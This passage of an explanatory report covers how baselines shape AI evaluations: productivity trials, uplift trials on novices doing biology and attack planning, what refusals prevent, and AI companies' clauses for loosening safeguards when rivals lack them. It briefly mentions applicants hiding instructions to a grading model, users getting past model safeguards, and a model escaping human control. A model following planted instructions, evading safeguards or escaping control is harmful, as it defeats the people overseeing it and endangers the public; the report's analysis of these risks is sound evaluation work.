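For the developers who declined to take part in METR's study, working without AI was no longer a serious alternative. An employer who banned AI might lose staff or lead them to use it secretly. Working without AI also stops being an option when nobody left can do the work by hand, or when the only decision is which AI product to buy.

An alternative can serve as the baseline if the decision-maker could bring it about and would consider doing so. Otherwise, the baseline should be what people would really use, which is usually the AI tools they already have. In a hypothetical company, developers finish 100 tasks a month without AI, 130 with their current assistant and 135 with a new one. The seller of the new assistant can truthfully advertise a 35% gain over working without AI, but the company would gain about 4% by switching, which is the figure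 to compare with the price.

A trial for this company should let the comparison group carry on with its current assistant, and record which version it uses and how often. Few developers would refuse to join or hold back tasks, because nobody would have to give anything up. The result will date quickly, though. "Current tools" in early 2025 and in late 2026 are very different comparators, so a gain of 4% over one can't be set beside a gain of 4% over the other. Repeating a few tasks with an old model that stays available would help to connect the results. (Trials of dangerous tasks face the same choice of comparator.)

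Some decisions still need a baseline without AI. A hospital has to know how its doctors would cope if the system failed. A school can ban AI from an exam, so working without it remains a real option there. A government that wants to know AI's total effect on productivity can't learn it by comparing one assistant with the next. Evaluators who expect to need an unaided baseline should measure it early, while people are still willing to work without AI.

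### Comparing with a process nobody has graded

Sometimes the old process is still available, but nobody knows how good it is. For example, an organisation may have had two people score every grant application for twenty years without ever checking whether they chose the right projects. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with such a process when the correct answers are missing.

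The MARIA paper describes four reasons why correct answers may be missing. Some are unknowable, such as whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released on bail. Some arrive years later, as when a supplier turns out to be fraudulent. Some cost too much to establish, and others the organisation could collect but would rather not. MARIA therefore estimates marginal risk without measuring either system's absolute risk. It covers several kinds of risk, including errors, unfairness, loss of privacy and cost.

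Evaluators can compare two systems using three kinds of measurement. *Predictability* is how consistent a system's answers are when the same input is repeated or reworded. *Capability* includes test scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. *Interaction dominance* is measured through games between the systems, such as trying to change each other's mind. One system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither system meets this standard, the evaluator should call them incomparable and say what further tests could decide between them.

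Chen and colleagues tried the first half of this procedure on an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores are too far apart. The organisation wanted to replace one of the two with a language model. The model gave stable scores, though it was slightly more sensitive to rewording than the human reviewers. It agreed with a human reviewer less often than two humans agreed with each other, and its scores may have slightly favoured large suppliers. It saved time but created new risks, such as applicants hiding instructions to the model in their documents. Under MARIA's rule, the arrangements with and without the model look incomparable.

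The method assumes that the existing process carries an acceptable risk, but that risk may be unknown. Agreement and consistency can also be poor measures of correctness. If both human reviewers favour applicants from famous universities, they will agree with each other, and a fairer model will look unreliable. A model trained on their past scores would agree with them closely and repeat the same bias. MARIA warns against using agreement in that situation.

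Very small differences can also mislead, because they may be due to chance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to assessing contract bids, using 200 artificial cases. Decisions by a person and an AI system were inconsistent 0.2% less often than decisions by two people, and the paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse and slightly better. But 0.2% of 200 cases is less than half a case. If about one decision in ten is inconsistent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

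Limited money is better spent checking the cases where the old and new processes disagree. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping expert checks for critical or high-risk disagreements. For yes-or-no decisions, it makes sense to check disagreements in general, because when two processes give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases can't affect which makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose an organisation runs both processes on 1,000 applications and they agree on 900. Experts examine the other 100 and find that the new process was right about 60 and the old one about 40. The new process therefore makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applications, however many of the other 900 both got wrong. If a reliable verdict takes three experts five hours each, checking only the disagreements takes 1,500 hours instead of 15,000, and checking a random sample of them would take even less time.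 To find out whether either process is any good, the organisation would also have to check some of the 900.

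## Baselines in tests of dangerous capabilities

AI companies test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Many have published a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and the safeguards they then apply. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that these frameworks are most useful for risks that a model heightens. A model that helps only about as much as a search engine doesn't heighten the risk. The tests therefore measure how much more harm someone could do with the model than with what they already have.

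A company has a reason to choose a weak baseline when selling a product but a strong one when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a strong baseline makes the model's added risk look small.

### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

The marginal-risk approach took shape in an argument about open models, which anyone can download and run. Some researchers warned that these models gave accurate answers about dangerous pathogens. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought the two sides were often analysing different parts of the problem. They proposed six steps for a complete analysis, adapted from computer security:

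1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six couldn't show that open models had made anything worse, though their findings weren't necessarily wrong.

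In two trial runs of the framework, the marginal risk was low for software that finds security holes automatically, since attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. The marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without any skill target a specific person, and the defences were poor. The low estimate for security software depends on defenders keeping the better tools and on stronger models not changing the balance between attackers and defenders, so both assumptions need to be checked again before the estimate is applied to today's models.

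The fourth step doesn't specify a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues mostly used existing technology as the baseline, but they also suggested comparing an open release with a restricted one, in which people can use the model only through the company's servers. They warned against assuming that the restricted release is safe, since its safeguards can fail. The framework also leaves out the benefits of a release, so it isn't enough to decide whether a company should go ahead.

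### Four comparison groups and one limit

Trials of dangerous capabilities have no standard control group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who had run, or were running, trials of how AI affects people's performance. Some had limited their control group to basic internet search or to tools without AI. Others had given it a human expert or different software.

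The choice of baseline can determine whether a model needs stronger protection, as a hypothetical test shows. Novices with internet access succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time. They succeed 14% of the time if they also have last year's model, and 18% if they instead have the new model with its safeguards switched off. The company's safety framework requires stronger protection for any model with an uplift of more than 5 percentage points.

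| Comparison group | Success rate | With the new model (18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 8 points higher |
| Internet and last year's model | 14% | 4 points higher |
| Internet and an expert to ask | 30% | 12 points lower |
| Internet and the new model with its safeguards on | 11% | 7 points higher |

The new model exceeds the 5-point limit if the control group has only the internet, but not if the control group also has last year's model. Novices with the new model succeed 18% of the time in both cases.

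The 4-point figure is the better estimate of what the release adds if anyone can still download last year's model. If the company has switched that model off, or if the model reliably refuses such requests, an attacker can't use it and the 8-point figure is closer. A government preparing for attacks also needs the 8-point figure, because its defences have to cope with everything AI has added so far.

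The expert is a poor baseline for deciding whether the model is safe, because few people who want to cause harm have an expert willing to help them, just as few users of a therapy chatbot have a therapist. But comparing the model with an expert shows how close it comes to replacing one.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the limits many companies set often refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the people in the baseline already have AI.

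A stronger baseline also makes danger harder to detect. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 18%. If a stronger baseline raises the starting rate to 14%, the trial needs about 1,300 in each group to detect a rise to 18%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants across all groups. A company that compares its new model with last year's in a trial of that size will probably find no significant difference, even if a real one exists.

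### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most published trials have asked people to answer questions or write plans. By contrast, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people work in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The instructions gave them goals but no methods.

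Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post in them. The other 77 had all of that plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Everyone, including the control group, had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

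*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so an internet-only control group may not be free of it. Hong and colleagues blocked both chatbots and AI summaries. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to some use of AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

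| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, people who stayed for nearly the whole study | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

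AI made no significant difference to the core sequence. The evidence that it helped with cell culture is more suggestive. The AI group completed that task about six days sooner, and among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the chance of seeing a gap this large if AI made no difference (*P*) was below the customary 0.05. However, cell culture was one of several secondary outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers check, the more likely one is to look significant by luck.

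The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing how few people had finished. In that model, the success rate with AI is most likely about 1.4 times the rate without it, and a ratio above 2.6 is improbable. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. AI therefore seems to have helped people start and get further, but not finish within eight weeks.

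The cell culture result also shows why a trial like this needs a control group. More than two thirds of the novices with AI succeeded at a task that usually takes hands-on teaching, but so did more than half of the control group, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A company that had tested only the people with AI might have attributed their success to the AI.

### What a null result leaves open

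The main result doesn't show that the models of mid-2025 were harmless. The plausible range for the core sequence runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. A 5-point limit like the one in the invented test falls inside that range, so the company couldn't have used the trial to determine whether a model had crossed it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Only 6.6% of the control group did. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate by nearly 6 points, to about 12%.

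The trial sets no upper limit for later models. Much stronger models have come out since August 2025, some companies build tools specifically for biology, and people have had more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues say the result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether AI would help with those steps.

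The trial does provide a starting point for a repeat. If researchers gave the same tasks to a new group with today's models and 20% completed the sequence, they could compare this with the 5.2% and 6.6% from 2025. They would also need a new internet-only group, because the internet and the participants will have changed.

A different task can give a very different result with the same comparator. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores.

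Averaging this result with the laboratory trial's would be a mistake, because answering a question about an experiment and carrying it out are different skills, and language models are strongest at the first. The computer study also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Uplift could therefore rise without any new release, as people learn to use the same models better.

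Small trials can still be useful if researchers observe the participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone. The pilot had too few participants for a statistically significant result, but by observing them the researchers identified points where controls might hinder malicious users while still letting legitimate users work.

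### How two companies chose their comparators

Amazon compared a search engine with a model it had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

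The control group had internet access through a traditional search engine. One group worked with the model from the start, and another wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with it. Amazon counted an uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for writing from scratch and for revising.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a retest. Without a control group, Amazon would have had cause for alarm in all four areas, because experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction. But in three of the areas, the model gave its users no material advantage over people with a search engine.

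In the revision comparison, people revised their plans on a second day, but nobody revised a plan using only a search engine, so any improvement includes the benefit of a second attempt. The trial of the diagnostic system RaDaR avoided this problem by giving both groups of doctors a second look. Amazon's rule limits the problem by also requiring an uplift in the comparison of plans written from scratch, which has a proper control group.

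Gupta and colleagues define uplift as going beyond publicly available research and tools. Taken literally, those tools include AI models that anyone can download, but the control group didn't have them. Leaving them out was the cautious choice, because if the control group had used a capable open model, even the radiological uplift might have fallen below the limit, and Amazon might not have changed anything.

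Reflection AI made the opposite choice for Beam, an open model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Part of the evidence comes from automated tests of Beam and 12 other open models. In a test of general molecular biology, Beam answered 48.5% of the questions correctly and came eighth, well behind the leader, Kimi K3, with 59.3%. Beam looks much stronger compared with human experts, because a score of 33% is enough to beat the median expert.

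Comparing Beam with other open models is defensible because people can already get those models. But this test compares only what models know, and Reflection AI acknowledges that the scores don't establish whether a model would improve anyone's laboratory work.

### When the users change

The people in a trial and the tools available to them keep changing. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would gain little from AI, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another said that safety researchers often confuse how well people can use a model today with how well they will use it a few years after its release.

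In the invented test, novices succeed 18% of the time with the new model. Suppose that two more years of everyday practice with AI raise this to 25%, while novices with only the internet stay at 10%. The model's uplift has then grown from 8 points to 15. A company that controls access can add safeguards in response, but it can't recall an open model because people already have copies. A company that plans an open release therefore has more reason to test people who are already skilled with AI, even if most novices today are not.

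If testers keep using an internet-only comparison group, the result becomes less realistic as open models improve and ordinary software comes with AI built in. If they update the group to use newer AI, they risk what one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem, in which each step is small and nobody notices the total. Suppose four successive models each raise novices' success rate by 4 points, starting from 10%. Each model stays within a 5-point limit when compared with the one before, but novices now succeed 26% of the time.

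The practitioners suggested agreeing on standard control groups for common settings and always describing the tool or way of working that AI displaces. Some also wanted companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers, so that studies years later could still use an old model for comparison. A reference point can also be a date. Anthropic had chosen 2023 when the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members.

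A company doesn't have to choose only one comparison, though. If it publishes all three success rates, 10%, 14% and 18%, readers can calculate both the 8-point and the 4-point increase. If it publishes only "an uplift of 4 points", they can't tell how far the total has risen.

### What a refusal prevents

The value of a safeguard also depends on a baseline. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could estimate that value as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The developer estimates the existing risk if nobody had the AI assistant, the risk with an unprotected assistant, and how much the safeguards reduce that second risk. The result is the difference between the risk with safeguards and the existing risk.

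In the invented test, novices succeed 10% of the time without the model, 18% with the unprotected model and 11% with the protected one. The protected model adds 1 percentage point, and the safeguards appear to prevent 7.

But the novices in the protected group had only the internet to fall back on. Outside the trial, a refused user might open another model. For each user, a complete refusal prevents

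(chance of success with the model's help) − (chance of success with whatever they do next).

The shares in this table are invented too, and it assumes that anyone can download last year's model.

| What the refused user does next | Share of users | Chance of success | What the refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 10% | 0% | 18 points |
| Searches the internet | 20% | 10% | 8 points |
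| Uses last year's model | 70% | 14% | 4 points |

On average, a refusal prevents

0.1 × 18 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.2 points.

A company that counts each refusal as a prevented attempt credits itself with the full 18 points, almost three times what it should. The opposite mistake is to assume that refusals achieve nothing because determined people always find another way.

The result depends heavily on the share who give up. If 30% gave up instead of 10%, and only 50% turned to last year's model, the average would rise to 9 points. This is why the example safety case estimates how much time an attacker would have to spend and how many people would be willing to spend it. A safeguard that only slows attackers down can still prevent harm if enough of them give up.

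If an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, a refusal doesn't hinder people who switch to it. This can make each company's safeguards look useless when judged alone. Suppose two companies have equally strong models. If one company's model helps everyone, refusals by the other prevent nothing, but if both refuse, a user who falls back on the internet scores 8 points lower. The companies should therefore estimate the combined effect of their safeguards as well as the effect of each company's own.

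Companies know little about what users do after a refusal, because they can't see what those users do elsewhere. In a trial, testers could give one group the model with safeguards and another the model without them, and let both use any other public tool, including older open models. Comparing the groups' results would give a more realistic estimate of what the safeguards prevent than a trial in which refused participants can't use other tools.

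Refusal rates are not a substitute for comparison with a baseline. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection AI's own tests, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm this prevents. In the study Zhang reports, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

Measuring the harm from refusals requires the same kind of baseline. Beam complies with 81.5% of harmless requests. A student who is refused but finds the answer in a textbook loses a few minutes. A doctor in a remote clinic with nobody else to ask could lose much more, even though both refusals lower the compliance rate equally.

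## Using other companies' models as the baseline for risk

A refusal prevents little harm if the user can get the same help from another company's model. For this reason, several AI companies' safety frameworks let them weaken or omit a safeguard if a rival has already released an equally capable model without it. The rival's model then serves as the baseline for judging risk.

The argument is strongest when someone wants to build a weapon and needs only one helpful model. If company A's model refuses dangerous requests and everyone it refuses goes to company B's equally capable model, which has no safeguards, the marginal risk of removing A's safeguards is zero, however high the absolute risk is. A's safeguards would then not be worth keeping, because they would prevent no harm while turning away some harmless users and using computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the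 Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need.

### What six companies had written by October 2025

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these rules for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and at least six compared risk with rivals' models, some explicitly and some by implication.

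| Company | Date of the text | Key words | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Security may be lower for a model whose capabilities don't meet this description, if the other models have weaker security |
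| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | The test for whether a model poses a critical risk |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "including currently available open-weights models" | The existing tools with which Microsoft compares a new model |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | What a model must exceed to count as dangerous |

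The texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply once a company has found that a model needs protection, and they allow it to provide less. At Meta, Microsoft and possibly Amazon, a rival's model can affect whether the new model counts as dangerous in the first place. This is harder for outsiders to notice. A company that drops a safeguard has something to announce, but a company whose model never reached the threshold doesn't. (Amazon's "existing tools" may not include other models, since its trial of attack plans left them out.)

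Meta's test is the most permissive if taken literally. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical under the test, because the attack could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

These rules were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The company added the broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no similar clause in their first frameworks and added one in 2025.

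### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the most detailed conditions for lowering safety requirements in response to a rival's model. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

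The requirement to be more protective than the rival offers little protection by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 21% and still meet the requirement, but it would then let through 79% of dangerous requests instead of 5%. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, which is the hardest to check.

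Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Under the framework, its safety advisory group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a public acknowledgement at this step.

According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the framework to a new model in *Path to Astra*, which linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that had introduced the clause. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for safety cases as work in progress. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a rewritten *Preparedness Framework* by early December, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive.

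OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, contains no such clause. The omission doesn't cancel the older clause, because OpenAI describes its practices across both documents.

### Anthropic's policy since July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed more. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' behaviour creates a commitment:

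| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment if necessary while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
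| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In this appendix, competitors' behavior can raise Anthropic's standards but not lower them. But if even one competitor with a highly capable model is careless, neither of the table's commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and its competitors aren't all safe. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but it doesn't commit to one.

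A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expects from future models, so the gap could soon matter.

The policy is stronger on reporting. Anthropic must publish the absolute risk that each threat still poses after its safeguards, and must admit when that risk is significant even if its own contribution to the total is small. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument about other companies plays a major role, the chief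 executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

These rules make it harder to obscure a large total risk by citing a small marginal one. But Anthropic still judges whether the comparison played a "major role" in its own decision.

### Baselines before and after AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, names the two baselines these companies choose between. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used.

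In the invented test of novices, the new model adds 8 percentage points to a pre-AI baseline and 4 to a post-AI one.

Some current thresholds specify a date for the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a scarce specialist whom a team would otherwise need, and gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". The models of 2023 could already answer many questions that the tools of 2021 could not, so a new model will tend to look slightly less dangerous against the later baseline.

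A fixed-date baseline also has a weakness, because once one model has clearly passed the threshold, its successors probably will too. The comparison then no longer distinguishes a small increase in danger from a large one. A company deciding between two versions of a model needs the post-AI figure to make that distinction.

The workshop paper mainly warns that post-AI baselines can create a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the risks, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

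### How small allowances add up

Suppose a rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available, and each company uses the whole allowance. After *n* releases, the riskiest model is

1.1<sup>n</sup>

times as risky as at the start. If the rule instead compares every model with the same original one, the limit stays at 1.1.

| Number of releases | Limit with a moving baseline | Limit with a fixed baseline |
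|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.10 |

Five companies that each release two models a year would raise the risk to 2.59 times its starting level in a year. No company would have broken the rule, and each could truthfully report an increase of only 10%.

The table shows the most risk the rule permits, and some models will add less. But more capable models tend to be more dangerous before anyone adds safeguards, so there is steady pressure toward higher risk. Each increase would also be hard to detect in tests. If novices succeed 14% of the time with the riskiest existing model, a 10% relative increase raises that to 15.4%, and a trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

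Medicine has a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, such as the MASAI trial of breast screening, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. A slightly worse treatment can be worthwhile if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects, but small losses can add up over successive trials, which statisticians call *biocreep*. Suppose one drug cures 80% of patients, and each new drug is tested against the previous one with a permitted loss of 5 percentage points. The fifth drug could then cure only 60%. If 60% of patients recover on a placebo, the fifth drug is useless, even though every drug passed its trial.

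The usual protection is to compare new drugs with the best established treatment instead of the latest one, and to limit the permitted loss of effectiveness to a fraction of that treatment's advantage over placebo. The placebo remains a fixed baseline even though no patient in the new trial receives it. An AI company could similarly limit the risk a new model may add to a fraction of the difference in risk between today's riskiest model and a pre-AI baseline.

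A moving baseline doesn't always make things worse. European transport regulation applies a principle to railways called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule doesn't let a new system qualify just by matching the most dangerous one still running. If each new signalling system happens to be 5% safer than the last, ten of them reduce the risk by 40%, and no later system may undo the improvement.

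This rule is harder to apply to AI. A new signalling system usually replaces the old one, whereas a new AI model is added to the existing ones. A more capable model may also do things that no earlier model could, so there may be no comparable system for it to match.

### When a rival's model makes a safeguard pointless

A company that wants to lower a safeguard because of a rival has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them wouldn't raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of these.

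A rival's model is hard to assess, since companies have difficulty assessing even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare. Its safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and different methods can work equally well. Companies have sometimes tested one another's models, which helps, but a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate a rival's precautions.

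Errors become more likely when the baseline is the worst of several rivals. Suppose a company checks five competitors and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any one of them is dangerous and unprotected. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%.

One false alarm would be enough to justify lowering a safeguard, so careful averages across the industry wouldn't prevent the mistake.

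**Whether attackers would switch.** The simple argument assumes that everyone whom A refuses goes to B. But some people won't know that B's model can help, or will find it difficult to use, especially if they have to run it on their own computers. In another invented example, 1,000 people try the dangerous task from the novice test. A's product is much better known, so 900 of them start there and 100 start with B's unprotected model. Everyone succeeds 18% of the time with an unprotected model and 10% with only the internet. If a share *s* of the people whom A refuses switch to B and the rest fall back on the internet, removing A's safeguards adds

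900 × (1 − s) × 0.08 = 72(1 − s)

successful attempts. If 90% would switch, that is about 7. If only 30% would, it is about 50, even though an equally capable model without safeguards was available all along. Attackers may also combine models. If A's is better at planning and B's at writing code, someone with both could do more than someone with either.

**Harms that grow with the number of users.** Some people come to harm without trying to misuse anything, for instance by following bad medical advice. For these harms, a rival's carelessness is almost irrelevant. Suppose safeguards reduce the number of people seriously harmed from 5 per million users to 1. Company A has safeguards and 50 million users, so 50 people are harmed. Company B has no safeguards and 5 million users, so 25 people are harmed. If A drops its safeguards to match B, 250 of A's users are harmed, and the extra 200 are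 no better off because B's product was already unsafe.

The risk from a rival's model doesn't justify adding the same risk again, because the risks can add together. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. Two such models could double the chance of an escape, and if several escaped they might make each other more dangerous.

The companies' argument is strongest for preventing theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing another. The downloadable model's capabilities are also easier to verify, because anyone can test it. Google DeepMind's security clause is close to this case. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparison with open models for security,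 but is less clear about safeguards against other risks. A company should still check that its model has no advantage over the open one.

### The companies' case for looking at rivals

Anthropic justified its 2026 policy by arguing that a careful company could make the world more dangerous by ignoring its rivals. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

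An example shows how strong this argument can be. Three companies are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI system. The careful company's system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the other two would have a 20% chance. The overall risk is

(5 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 15%.

If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 20%. Its own system has an absolute risk of 5%, but a marginal risk of minus 5 percentage points, because the system might replace something worse. Under a policy based only on the 5%, the company would have to stop, and everyone would be less safe.

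The result assumes that the careful company doesn't change how its rivals behave. Suppose its presence makes them hurry, and the risk from each of their systems rises from 20% to 30%. The overall risk with all three is then about 22%, which is higher than if the careful company had never taken part. Its participation increases the overall risk whenever the risk from each rival's system rises above 27.5%. Nobody can measure these numbers, and a company that wants to continue will easily believe the favourable ones.

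*EAs forgot what marginal means*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (EAs), argues that people often declare a particular future inevitable and then use it as the baseline for "marginal" decisions, although it is only a prediction. Anthropic's 2025 clause had this problem, since it could apply when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. If the rival then failed or improved its safeguards, Anthropic would have lowered its own for nothing.

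The argument also supports continuing to develop AI more than it supports weaker safeguards. The case for weakening a safeguard depends on whether keeping it would make the company fall behind the frontier. Monitoring that requires 20% more computing might be a serious handicap if no rival used it, but a filter that blocks a few dangerous biology questions probably wouldn't be. A company that relies on this argument should therefore show how much each safeguard weakens its competitive position instead of treating them all as a burden.

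### Everyone can point to everyone else

Each company can make the same argument about the others. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. It describes a hypothetical laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and objects to letting that laboratory feel responsible only for the danger it adds beyond what others already pose.

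The post also argues that with only three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's marginal risk should be just three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* disagreed, using an example of three developers with very high individual risks. Both can be right. If *n* developers each have an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the last one adds

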